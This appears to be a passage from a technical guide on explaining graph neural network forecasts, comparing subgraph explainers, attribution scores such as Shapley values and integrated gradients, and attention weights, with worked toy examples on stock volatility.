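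The cut-off matters more than users may expect because the default search is short. PyTorch Geometric runs the Adam optimiser for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and Adam usually moves each entry of $M$ by no more than about the learning rate per step. An entry that starts at 0 can therefore reach about 1 or −1, giving a mask value of 0.73 or 0.27. Many mask values may still be moving towards 0 or 1 when the search stops.

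GNNExplainer can select input features as well as edges by learning a feature mask. In the original design, the mask has one value per feature, shared by all nodes. For Wade's stocks, it could select five-day volatility for every stock in the explanation, but not five-day volatility for one stock and trading volume for another. PyTorch Geometric also allows a separate value for each feature of each node.

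Removing a feature means choosing a value to replace it. A volatility of zero is very unusual, so it still gives the model information. Ying and colleagues replace a masked feature with values drawn from its distribution in the data. PyTorch Geometric's code multiplies the feature by its mask value, which moves it towards zero. This makes more sense if the modeller has standardised the features, because zero is then the average.

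### When the output is a number

A forecast of volatility or demand has no classes, and the entropy objective stops working. Suppose the model's output is the mean of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance $s^2$. The entropy of that distribution is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e s^2)$$

The mean does not appear in this formula, so when the variance is fixed, every subgraph has the same entropy, even one with no edges, and the objective cannot rank them. If the model also forecasts the variance, the entropy differs between subgraphs, but the objective selects the subgraph that gives the lowest variance, whatever the forecast mean is.

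Cross-entropy does carry over. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original forecast and $\hat{y}_S$ the forecast from the subgraph. The cross-entropy between the two Gaussian distributions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e s^2) + \frac{(\hat{y}_S - \hat{y})^2}{2s^2}$$

Only the second term depends on the subgraph, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the squared gap between the two forecasts. With the penalties added, the objective becomes

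$$\min_M\ \big(\hat{y}_M - \hat{y}\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{(j,k)} m_{jk} + \lambda_2\,\overline{H}(m)$$

where $\hat{y}_M$ is the forecast with the mask applied, $m_{jk}$ are the mask values, $\overline{H}(m)$ is their average entropy, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

Current software uses squared error to explain regression models. When the user selects regression, PyTorch Geometric computes the mean squared error between the masked output and a target value (*Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.base*). In the Deep Graph Library forum thread *GNN Explainer for Regression Task*, the advice to a user with the same problem is to replace the first term of the loss with squared error.

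*RegExplainer* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from the observation that the usual cross-entropy between classes does not apply to continuous outputs. It compares the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes before its final output, instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution. It trains an explainer with a contrastive loss, which rewards an explanation whose representation is close to that of a similar graph and far from that of a dissimilar one. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 86.3% over other explainers on three artificial datasets and one real one.

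RegExplainer is designed for models that produce one number for a whole graph, so a forecaster would have to treat each target's neighbourhood as a separate graph. Its contrastive loss is also harder to interpret than a squared gap. A squared gap of 0.09 means the forecast moved by 0.3, but a contrastive loss can't be converted into units of volatility or demand. For forecasts, the squared gap seems the better starting point.

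Unlike cross-entropy between classes, the squared gap has the disadvantage of depending on the units. PyTorch Geometric's default size penalty is 0.005 times the sum of the mask values. If the toy volatilities are in per cent, dropping all three neighbours raises the squared gap by 3.24 and lowers the penalty by only 0.015. If the same data are in decimals, so that 2.2% becomes 0.022, dropping all three raises the squared gap by 0.000324 and still lowers the penalty by 0.015. The best mask is now empty, although the model and the data are the same. One remedy, based on the formula for cross-entropy, is to divide the squared gap by $2s^2$, with $s^2$ estimated from the model's forecast errors. Penalties should then have a similar effect in any units.

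Users also have to choose the value that the masked forecast should match. PyTorch Geometric's *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* distinguishes explanations of the model, which should reproduce its prediction, from explanations of the "phenomenon", which should match the observed outcome. If the first toy stock's volatility turned out to be 1.6, node 2 alone would be a perfect explanation of the phenomenon, even though the model forecast 2.2. An analyst who wants to know what the model relies on needs an explanation of the model. The guide's regression example is set to explain the phenomenon, so anyone adapting it to explain a model's forecasts should check this setting.

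### Targets that mostly repeat their own past

Many forecasting targets are persistent, meaning the next value is usually close to the last. A model of such a series gives most of the weight to the target's own past, which makes the choice of neighbours much less certain.

If the toy weights change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.95 and 0.05, the forecast becomes 1.10. It would be 1.05 with only node 2, 1.20 with only node 4, 1.125 with nodes 2 and 4, and 0.95 with no neighbours. Every subset gives nearly the right forecast because most of the forecast comes from the target's own value.

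The subsets rank in the same order as before, but each squared gap is 144 times smaller, so other parts of the objective can decide the result. With a penalty of 0.005 per edge, the best choice is to keep all three neighbours under the original weights, but only node 2 or only node 3 under the persistent weights. The neighbours' relative contributions have not changed, so the explanation is smaller only because of the penalty. If the gaps are also smaller than the variation between models trained from different seeds, the choice of neighbours may reflect little more than the seed the analyst used.

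Forecasting the change in volatility instead of its level does not help. It subtracts the same number from both forecasts and leaves the gap between them as it was. A more useful approach is to measure each gap against the gap left by dropping every neighbour:

$$R(S) = 1 - \frac{(\hat{y}_S - \hat{y})^2}{(\hat{y}_{\text{none}} - \hat{y})^2}$$

The ratio is 0.97 for {2, 4}, 0.89 for {2} and 0.56 for {4} under both sets of weights. The denominator should be reported too, because a high ratio means little if the neighbours hardly affect the forecast.

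When edges run in both directions, a model with two or more layers can pass the target's own state to a neighbour in one layer and back in the next. Part of what looks like the neighbour's contribution then comes from the target's own past.

### What the mask values measure

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) shows that GNNExplainer's mask often depends mainly on the sign of each edge's gradient, which indicates whether a slightly stronger edge would raise or lower the model's output. An edge with a mask value of 0.9 therefore doesn't necessarily have a stronger influence than one with a value of 0.6.

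Their clearest result is for a binary classifier with one linear layer, where the subgraph with the highest mutual information consists of exactly those neighbours that push the output towards the predicted class. For deeper models, they consider one edge at a time. The best mask value is 1 if strengthening the edge raises the output at every mask value from 0 to 1, and 0 if it always lowers the output. A strong edge and a weak one that push in the same direction therefore get the same value.

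The penalties do not restore the missing information. The size penalty pushes every edge's mask value towards zero with the same constant strength, which removes edges that have almost no effect on the forecast. The entropy penalty has no effect on average at the start, when mask values are near 0.5, and later speeds up each value's movement in the direction set by the first step.

He and Mishne tested this by comparing GNNExplainer's masks with those from a much simpler rule, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks have the same pattern. The similarity was 0.998 when a one-layer model decided whether a node has more red or blue neighbours, and 0.847 in a harder task, where a four-layer model predicted how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one. On real datasets, an edge's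 gradient seldom changed sign between mask values of 0 and 1 when the model classified nodes. When it classified whole graphs, almost all the gradients changed sign, so the theoretical condition failed, but GNNExplainer's masks often still resembled those from the simple rule.

These results are about classification, and they do not transfer directly to forecasts. With a squared gap, the gradient of the loss for one edge is

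$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m_{jk}}(\hat{y}_M - \hat{y})^2 = 2(\hat{y}_M - \hat{y})\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_M}{\partial m_{jk}}$$

The sign now depends on whether the edge raises the forecast and whether the masked forecast is currently too high or too low. A regression mask can therefore include edges that lower the forecast. In the toy model, adding node 2 to {4} lowers the forecast from 3.4 to 2.5. That would count against node 2 if the objective rewarded a high output, but it reduces the squared gap because 2.5 is closer to 2.2.

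A mask value shows how useful an edge was to the search, given the other edges and the penalties, not how much volatility one stock passed to another. To find out how much an edge matters, the analyst has to change it and recompute the forecast.

### Other ways to search

GNNExplainer runs a new optimisation for every forecast. PGExplainer instead trains a small neural network to score edges, using many predictions from the same model. Once trained, this network can score the edges behind a new forecast without further optimisation. According to PyTorch Geometric's guide, the library's version of PGExplainer scores only edges and raises an error if the user requests explanations for nodes or features.

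Using the same scoring network for every day and target makes the explanations easier to compare, which helps an analyst look for recurring connections. However, the network may miss a connection that mattered on only one unusual day, because it learns from typical cases.

He and Mishne class SubgraphX as a search-based method because it uses a heuristic to explore possible subgraphs. It removes nodes step by step and scores the remaining candidates with approximate Shapley values, which average a candidate's contribution over different combinations of other nodes. Each candidate is a real subgraph with no fractional edges, so SubgraphX avoids the gap between a mask and the subgraphs it represents. However, the search requires many model evaluations and can still miss the best subgraph.

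GraphMask gives each edge a separate mask value in every layer, which is useful because the same edge can carry different data in different layers. In the five-node toy graph, the edge from node 4 to node 1 carries only node 4's own data in the first layer, but also node 5's in the second. GraphMask can drop the edge in one layer and keep it in the other, while GNNExplainer uses one mask value for both.

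| Method | What it searches over | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Mask values for one forecast | A value for each edge and, optionally, each feature |
| PGExplainer | Settings of a network that scores edges across many forecasts | A value for each edge in any forecast |
| SubgraphX | Whole subgraphs for one forecast | One connected subgraph |
| GraphMask | Mask values for each edge in each layer | A set of edges for each layer |

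GNNExplainer, run several times from different starting points, is a reasonable first choice for finding which direct neighbours lie behind one forecast. If there are only about a dozen neighbours, trying every subset is better. GraphMask is more informative when the analyst wants to know whether information came from further away.

These methods can only return edges that are already in the graph, and the meaning of an edge depends on how the modeller built the graph. Dairi, Harrou and Sun (2026), in *Auto-Configured Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Site Pollution Prediction*, applied GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to forecasts of particle pollution in Salt Lake City. They had no distances between the monitors, so they trained a classifier to predict which monitor a reading came from and connected the monitors that it often confused. An edge in this graph therefore joins two places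 with similar readings. If an explainer selects that edge, the model may well rely on the similarity, but the selection is not evidence that polluted air moved from one place to the other.

### Graphs the model never saw in training

All these methods judge a subgraph by running the trained model on a reduced or weakened graph. The model was trained on complete graphs, so its output may be unreliable when the graph is very different, a problem called distribution shift. A large change in the forecast could mean that the missing edges contained important information, or only that the model was not trained on graphs with so few edges.

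In Wade's graph for the Covid crash, for example, an explanation with five neighbours replaces an average over about 433 stocks with a much noisier one. If the stock-specific parts of the neighbours' volatilities were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be about nine times as large with five neighbours as with 433. The model may respond badly to such inputs even if the explanation has picked the right five neighbours.

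Zhang and colleagues found this problem in regression. On four datasets, their models' predictions were close to the true values when made from complete graphs, but further away when made from the explanation subgraphs. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of fractional edge weights in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier to recognise which of two small patterns a graph contained, with every edge weight equal to 1. It remained accurate only while the weights stayed close to 1. In one case, it gave the wrong answer even though the pattern's edges had a weight of 0.9 and all others had a weight of 0.3.

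Fractional weights are probably less of a problem for forecasters such as the traffic model of Li and colleagues, which was trained on road graphs with weights between 0 and 1. But those weights stay fixed during training, so a mask that weakens most of a sensor's connections at once still creates a graph that was not in the training data.

One response is to fill the graph up again. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, combine the explanation from one graph with the unimportant part of another, drawn at random. If $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the explanation masks for the two graphs and $A_b$ is the adjacency matrix of the second, the mixed graph has the edge weights

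$$M_a^{\text{mix}} = M_a + (A_b - M_b)$$

The model then makes its prediction from a graph of ordinary size and density. In tests of MixupExplainer against known answers, this improved AUC, which measures how well a method ranks the right edges above the wrong ones, by up to 35.5%. RegExplainer uses the same idea for regression.

The approach assumes that the added part contains no further information about the prediction once the explanation is known. This can be reasonable for molecules, where a chemical group may determine a property and the rest of the molecule has little effect. It is harder to defend in forecasting, because a forecaster usually has only one network, and the natural source for the added part is the same network on another date. Neighbours taken from a calm date lower the forecast, while those taken from a crisis raise it. Common shocks would therefore enter the explanation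 through the part that should be neutral. Taking the added part only from days with a similar market-wide level would reduce this problem.

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes how the method weakens an edge. Multiplying a message by a mask value $\rho$ hides some of its information but also shrinks it. If every mask value is 0.5, the squared length of each message falls to a quarter in the first layer, and later layers receive states that are already too small. The change in the prediction therefore mixes the effect of hiding information with the effect of shrinking the messages. Luo and colleagues found this shift even when they used the known correct explanation as the mask, so better mask values alone would not remove it.

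Their alternative replaces part of the message $\mathbf{m}$ with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ of the same length:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}} = \sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The noise points in a random direction, so the average squared length of the message stays the same at every value of $\rho$. The method then searches for the few edges whose original messages are needed to recover the prediction. On eight benchmarks, NICE improved average recall, the share of correct edges found, by 8.67% over the best competing method.

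Those benchmarks all involved classifying whole graphs, and the benefits for forecasting are uncertain. A replacement message can have the same length as the original and still be implausible. In the toy model, node 4 sends the single number 5, so a replacement of the same length can only be 5 or −5, and a stock's volatility can't be negative. The toy model is also linear, so when noise fully replaces the message, the positive and negative values cancel and the average forecast is the same as if the message were zero. Any advantage has to come from the nonlinear parts of a real model.

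Chen and colleagues instead adapt the model to the masks by training a surrogate, a second model that learns from both the original graphs and versions with random edge weights. They then explain the surrogate. They prove that the surrogate and the original model have the same explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each prediction has a unique explanation. The second condition fails in the toy model, where {2, 4} and {3, 4} are equally good explanations. When variables move closely together, the surrogate could forecast as well as the original while using different neighbours, so the analyst should recompute the original model's forecast with any subgraph found by explaining the surrogate.

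## Score single nodes and features, and compare with the subgraph

A subgraph explanation identifies a few nodes and edges but does not show how much each one contributed. An attribution shows this by giving every node, edge or input feature its own score. Analysts often rank source nodes by these scores and treat the highest-ranked ones as the sources of the strongest spillovers. But common scoring methods can give the same source node different scores, and can even differ on whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

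### Four scores and their baselines

The simplest score is leave-one-out removal. If $\hat{y}$ is the forecast for the target node and $\hat{y}_{-j}$ is the forecast after the analyst removes source node $j$, the score is

$$\Delta_j = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-j}$$

In the toy model, where the volatilities are $x = (1, 2, 2, 5)$, removing node 4 lowers the forecast from 2.2 to 1.6, so its score is 0.6. Removing node 2 raises the forecast to 2.5, so its score is −0.3.

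These figures come from structural deletion, which removes the edge and recomputes everything that depends on the graph, here the average over the remaining neighbours. Message suppression instead sets the message to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the model still divides by three. Node 4 then scores 1.0 and node 2 scores +0.4. Occlusion, available in *GraphToolbox*, replaces the source node's inputs with a baseline, a reference value that represents the node's absence. With a baseline of 3, node 4 scores 0.4 and node 2 scores −0.2.

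A gradient needs no baseline. It is the rate at which the forecast responds to a small change in feature $f$ of node $j$:

$$g_{jf} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_{jf}}$$

Every neighbour in the toy model has a gradient of 0.6/3 = 0.2, whatever its value, so gradients do not show that node 4 is unusually volatile today. A gradient can also be zero for an important input. If a model stops responding to a neighbour once its volatility passes some level, the gradient above that level is zero, even though the neighbour has raised the forecast as far as it can. Ying and colleagues cite this problem, known as saturation, and argue that it is worse for edges, which are either present or absent. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compared the 10% of edges with the highest gradients against randomly chosen edges, for eight graph learning methods on eight classification datasets.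 Gradients consistently beat random choice for only a few of the methods.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, reduce the saturation problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{jf} = (x_{jf} - b_{jf}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_{jf}}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

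The scores add up to the actual forecast minus the forecast at the baseline. With a baseline of 3 for every node, the toy model's scores are −0.8 for the target's own value, −0.2 each for nodes 2 and 3, and 0.4 for node 4. They sum to −0.8, which is the actual forecast of 2.2 minus the baseline forecast of 3.

The Shapley value, which SubgraphX approximates, comes from game theory and averages the effect of adding a node over all combinations of the others. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ nodes to score, and let $v(T)$ be the forecast when only the nodes in $T$ keep their own data. Then

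$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big]$$

A node that never changes the forecast gets zero, two interchangeable nodes get equal scores, and the scores sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

An exact calculation needs a forecast for every subset of the nodes within the model's reach. That means at most 4,096 forecasts for the 12 French regions, which is manageable, but a stock with 43 neighbours requires sampling. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs for a molecule of 30 atoms from about a billion to 7,693. This reduction is possible because the prediction for the whole molecule sums over many small neighbourhoods. The forecast for one node has only one neighbourhood, so the number of runs still doubles with each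 node in it.

The table compares the scores in the toy model.

| Score | Nodes 2 and 3, each | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out, structural deletion | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value, structural deletion | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Leave-one-out, integrated gradients or Shapley value, baseline 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out, integrated gradients or Shapley value, baseline 3 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

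Three methods share each of the last two rows because the toy model is linear, so with a fixed baseline all three scores equal the node's weight times the gap between its value and the baseline. In this example, the choice of baseline therefore matters more than the choice between those methods. Node 2 has a volatility of 2, which raises the forecast relative to a baseline of 0 and lowers it relative to a baseline of 3.

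To trace spillovers, a typical value for the source node is usually the better baseline, because the analyst wants to know what the forecast would have been if that stock had followed its usual pattern that day. Muschalik and colleagues use the average of each feature over the whole graph. With that baseline, a stock that is always volatile would get a high score every day, so a separate average for each stock seems more suitable. Zero is a poor stand-in for missing data when it is also a common value. For instance, a return of zero means that the stock had a quiet day.

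A negative score is easy to misread. With a baseline of 3, node 2 scores −0.2 because its volatility is below the baseline, but its gradient is +0.2, so the forecast would rise if node 2 became more volatile.

### From feature scores to a node score

Most source nodes have several features, so a method that scores features produces several scores per node, which are usually added up. Suppose a stock's five-day volatility contributes +0.5 to another stock's forecast and its 63-day volatility contributes −0.4, as could happen if the model responds to recent volatility above the long-run level. The signed sum is 0.1, which makes the stock look unimportant. The sum of absolute values is 0.9, which shows that the model relies heavily on the stock but not whether the stock raised or lowered the forecast. Reporting both sums shows the net effect and how heavily the model relies on the stock. The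 same applies to averages over many days, since a source node that raises the forecast on half the days and lowers it on the rest can average zero.

Adding up the Shapley values of a node's features also favours nodes with more features. Suppose 0.6 of a forecast appears only when two features from bank A and one from bank B all have their actual values. If the analyst scores the features separately, each gets 0.2, so bank A gets 0.4 and bank B gets 0.2. If the analyst switches whole banks on and off instead, each bank gets 0.3. Leave-one-out scores are even less suitable for adding. Removing any one of the three features eliminates the full 0.6, so each feature scores 0.6 and bank A's total is 1.2. When the question is about nodes, it is better to score whole nodes.

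Some methods give scores without a sign. GNNExplainer's mask values, for example, do not show whether an edge raised or lowered the forecast. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a graph attention network that gives two separate explanations for a numerical prediction. One channel holds the evidence for a value above a reference point, usually the training data average, and the other holds the evidence for a value below it. Each channel gives every node and edge an importance between 0 and 1, and the model uses the node importances as weights when it computes its prediction.

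An extra term in the training objective keeps the positive and negative channels separate. It requires the importances in the positive channel alone to roughly predict the target in examples above the reference point, and those in the negative channel to do the same in examples below it. Teufel and colleagues then check the channels by suppressing one at a time. Suppressing the negative channel, for example, should raise the prediction.

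The test used 5,000 artificial graphs in which red patterns raised the target and blue patterns lowered it. The network's two channels identified the right nodes with an AUC of 0.94, although the network was not trained on the correct explanations. GNNExplainer scored 0.70 and gradients scored 0.73 on the simpler task of finding the relevant nodes regardless of sign. Their single explanations often highlighted only one of two opposing patterns.

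The test used somewhat different models for the different methods, so not all of that gap comes from the second channel. MEGAN has to replace the forecaster, so it cannot explain one that an analyst has already trained. It makes predictions for whole graphs and would need changes to forecast individual nodes. Its channels were occasionally reversed, so the suppression check is necessary. For an existing forecaster, integrated gradients or Shapley values are more practical, because they already have a sign relative to the baseline.

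### What changes the forecast and what reproduces it

Node 4 has the largest leave-one-out score in the toy model, and under structural deletion its Shapley value is ten times that of node 2. Yet, as the search by hand showed, the best subgraph with one neighbour excludes it. Both results are correct because leave-one-out measures what changes when one node is removed from the full graph, while a subgraph search finds nodes that are enough to reproduce the forecast by themselves.

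Removing node 4 matters because its value is far from the others, which is also why node 4 alone cannot approximate the average. The single-node score and the subgraph no longer conflict once the subgraph can have two neighbours, because both of the best pairs include node 4.

An analyst who wants to know why a forecast is higher than usual should start with removal or another attribution method, because a small subgraph could reproduce the forecast from a few moderately volatile stocks and omit the one stock in crisis. The subgraph is more useful for checking whether a short list of neighbours contains enough information to replace the whole neighbourhood.

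### Sources that duplicate each other

Leave-one-out can miss important nodes when one can replace another. Consider a model with two neighbours that responds only to the more volatile one:

$$\hat{y}_1 = 0.4\,x_1 + 0.6\,\max(x_2, x_3)$$

With $x = (1, 2, 2)$ the forecast is 1.6. Setting only one neighbour to zero does not change the forecast, because the other is still 2. Setting both to zero lowers it by 1.2. Leave-one-out therefore scores each neighbour 0, and a reader could conclude that the target does not depend on its neighbours. A subgraph search would return node 2 or node 3, chosen arbitrarily. The Shapley value gives each neighbour 0.6, the average of the 1.2 it adds when it is included before the other neighbour and the 0 it adds when it is included after.

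Integrated gradients are less stable than Shapley values. If $x_2$ rises slightly to 2.1, node 2 has the larger value all the way along the line from a baseline of zero, so it gets the whole 1.26 and node 3 gets nothing. If the two values swap the next day, the scores swap too. The Shapley values barely change, at 0.66 and 0.60.

Shapley values also hide some information. If the model uses the smaller of the two values instead of the larger, it responds only when both neighbours are volatile. The table compares the two models, where removing an input means setting it to zero.

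| | Larger of $x_2$ and $x_3$ | Smaller of $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with both neighbours | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Forecast with one neighbour | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Forecast with neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out score, each | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | −1.2 | +1.2 |

The Shapley values are identical, although either neighbour is enough in one model and both are necessary in the other. The interaction score in the last row distinguishes them. For nodes $j$ and $k$ and a set $T$ of other nodes, it is

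$$I_{jk}(T) = v(T \cup \{j,k\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T \cup \{k\}) + v(T)$$

This is the effect of adding both nodes minus the sum of their separate effects. A negative value indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates that the nodes reinforce each other. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets of other nodes:

$$I_{jk} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j,k\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}}\, I_{jk}(T)$$

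Muschalik and colleagues computed such interactions for a model of chlorine spreading through a water network based on Hanoi's. The interactions matched the direction of flow, although most of the prediction came from single nodes. This is encouraging, but the water flows were among the model's inputs, so the match does not show that the method could find an unknown route.

Interactions reveal redundancy in the model's formula but not in the data. Suppose banks 2 and 3 always have the same volatility. The rules $0.6\,x_2$, $0.6\,x_3$ and $0.3\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_3$ give the same forecast, and the random seed may determine which one the model learns. Bank 2 gets all, none or half of the credit, respectively, and the interaction is always zero. If both banks have a volatility of 2, removing them together lowers the forecast by 1.2 under all three rules. When sources are highly correlated, the group's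 score is therefore more reliable than its members' scores, and an analyst should report it first.

### A test with correlated inputs

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard scores confuse direct dependence with dependence that runs through another input. Its test uses two successive values of one series, an older value $u$ and a newer value $w = \delta u + \text{noise}$, and three simple forecasters:

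$$f_1 = \beta w, \qquad f_2 = \beta w + \gamma u, \qquad f_3 = \beta w + \gamma(w - \delta u)$$

The test of $f_3$ uses data without noise, so $w - \delta u$ is always zero and $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$. According to the paper, $u$ should score zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$, because it adds nothing once $w$ is known, and nonzero under $f_2$. The table shows some of the scores for $u$.

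| Method | $f_1$ (should be zero) | $f_2$ (should not be zero) | $f_3$ (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values, and ShapTime adapts them to time series. FIT replaces a missing value with a plausible one drawn from a model of the data. Dynamask learns a mask and replaces the values it hides with a smoothed version of the series.

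The results support a narrower criticism than the paper makes. One of its theorems states that Shapley values credit $u$ under $f_1$, but KernelSHAP gave it 0.00. With a fixed baseline, 0.00 is correct, because $f_1$ does not use $u$ and replacing it cannot change the forecast. The theorem's argument works when the analyst fills in missing inputs with their expected values given the known ones. Then learning $u$ changes the expected value of $w$, and $u$ gets some of the credit. In a graph model, this version could give a high score to a bank the model does not use, only because that bank moves together with one the model uses.

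The nonzero scores under $f_3$ reflect a more general problem. The methods change $u$ without changing $w$, which produces combinations that never occur in the data. Graph explanations do the same when they replace one bank's crisis values with values from a calm day and leave a nearly identical bank in crisis. This is the distribution shift described earlier, but with unfamiliar combinations of feature values instead of unfamiliar graphs.

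However, the paper's rule implies that $w$ should also score zero, because without noise it adds nothing once $u$ is known. Neither input would then explain a forecast that varies with both. Leave-one-out fails in the same way when neighbours are duplicates. Using realistic replacement values also has a drawback, since FIT missed the real effect of $u$ under $f_2$ and Dynamask barely detected it.

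### Data that remains after a node is removed

Leakage between node features makes a source node's score too low. If the target's own features already contain information about the source, the model can still use that information after the source node is removed.

Suppose the features of node 1 include the average volatility of the whole market, $m$, and the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_1 = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.4\,m + 0.4 \cdot \frac{x_2 + x_3 + x_4}{3}$$

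With $x = (1, 2, 2, 5)$, the market average is 2.5 and the forecast is 2.4. Deleting node 4 from the graph lowers the neighbours' average to 2 and the forecast to 2.0, a drop of 0.4. But the market average $m$ still includes node 4's value of 5. Recomputing $m$ from the other three stocks as well lowers the forecast to about 1.67, a total drop of 0.73. The ordinary removal test therefore misses nearly half of node 4's contribution.

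Sector averages have the same effect, as do edge weights that the modeller estimated from the source's past. To fix this, the modeller can remove the source's series from the raw data and recompute every feature and edge weight that used it.

Recomputing does not help when the target's own history already contains the information. Suppose an accident causes a queue on a motorway. Once the queue reaches the next sensor, that sensor's recent speeds reflect it, and the model may need little else to forecast slow traffic. The sensor near the accident then gets a low score, even though the accident caused the delay. A low score means the model gained little from the source beyond its other inputs, but the source may still have affected the target.

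In two electricity datasets, a node's own inputs already contained most of the information its neighbours could provide. Campagne and colleagues studied the consumption of 319 electricity clients using Moran's $I$, which is positive when connected nodes have similar values and close to zero when the connections are unrelated to the values. Moran's $I$ was 0.555 for consumption, but only 0.079 for the errors of a linear model fitted to each client's own inputs, including its past consumption. For 500 British low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply groups of homes, it fell from 0.192 to 0.063.

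The same overlap limits subgraph explanations. When Campagne and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to the French regions, it gave high values to connections along the Atlantic coast in several months. They point out that these values show which edges the model uses, but do not establish that the connected regions contain any information missing from each other's histories.

### Attention weights as a shortcut

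All the scores above require extra calculations after the forecast, and most need a baseline. Attention weights need neither, because the model computes and uses them to make the forecast. An analyst can also plot them over time.

But a neighbour's contribution to the forecast depends on its value as well as its attention weight. In the attention version of the toy model, the neighbours with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 contribute 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5, because node 4 has both the largest weight and the largest value. If its value were 0.5 and its weight stayed at 1/2, it would contribute only 0.15, less than either of the others. The weights also sum to 1 even if the forecast hardly depends on the neighbours, as in the persistent model, where the neighbours account for 5% of the weight.

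The original graph attention formula has a further limitation. The learned list $a$ splits into two parts, one for the target and one for the source, so the score is

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top W h_i + a_2^\top W h_j\big)$$

For a given target $i$, the first term is the same for every neighbour, and LeakyReLU preserves order. The ranking of the neighbours therefore depends only on $a_2^\top W h_j$, which does not involve the target. On a complete graph in which each node also attends to itself, every stock would have the same top source. Such a ranking may identify a prominent stock, but it cannot reveal a connection specific to one pair. *GraphToolbox* reports this problem on one graph of the French regions, where the attention weights reduced to a single score for each sending region. A later version, GATv2, allows the ranking to vary with the target.

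An edge is harder to score in a model with several layers, because it has a different weight in each layer and information may pass through further edges before it reaches the target. Researchers usually average the edge's weights over the layers. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) instead multiply the weights along each route from the edge to the target and add the products. In one of their examples, an edge into the target has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information from the first layer then passes through the target's link to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is $0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$, compared with a simple average of 0.575.

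To test the scores, they weakened one edge at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Across seven classification datasets, with the original attention design, the new score's correlation with this fall was 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for attention weights averaged over layers. This is the best evidence in favour of attention as an explanation, but it is weaker for GATv2, where the new score's correlation was only 0.03 to 0.27. The test may also favour explanations that use attention, because it weakened edges by changing their attention scores.

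Whether attention finds real connections is a separate question from whether it describes the model, and the evidence that it finds them is mixed. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) compared attention weights with 22 known physical links in a simulated chemical plant. None of the ten pairs with the most attention was a real link, while four of the ten most correlated pairs were. The top 50 pairs by attention included two links, and the top 50 by correlation included seven. The links among the 30 most correlated pairs were the most obvious ones, between valves and the measurements they control, yet attention missed most of them.

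Attention did better in the simulations of *Decoupling Distance and Networks* (2026), a study of methods for mapping risk across regions, where the attention component had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.81 with the true pattern of similarity between places. The predictions' error score was about 50% higher when the graph was built from the wrong variables instead of those that had generated the pattern. Similarity also has no direction, so recovering it is easier than finding which place affects which. Even *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), whose subtitle is "Explaining Causalities With Attention", reports the objection that weights learned purely from data need not match causal or physical relationships.

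In *Plugging Attention into Power Grids*, Campagne, Zehavi and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious about the attention weights of their French electricity model. They plotted the full set of weights at each time step and found separate clusters for winter, spring and summer. They take this as a sign that the model responds to seasonal conditions, but do not treat the weights as definitive indicators of causal influence. The clusters are not very surprising, because the model computes attention from inputs that include the date and the weather.

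They also trained the model on artificial data in which a known matrix determined how the series affected one another. The average attention weights did not resemble that matrix, and no simple transformation seemed to relate the two. But when the data alternated between two matrices, the weights formed two clear clusters, one for each matrix. So a change in attention weights over time may indicate that the relationships between regions have changed, even if the weights do not show what those relationships are.

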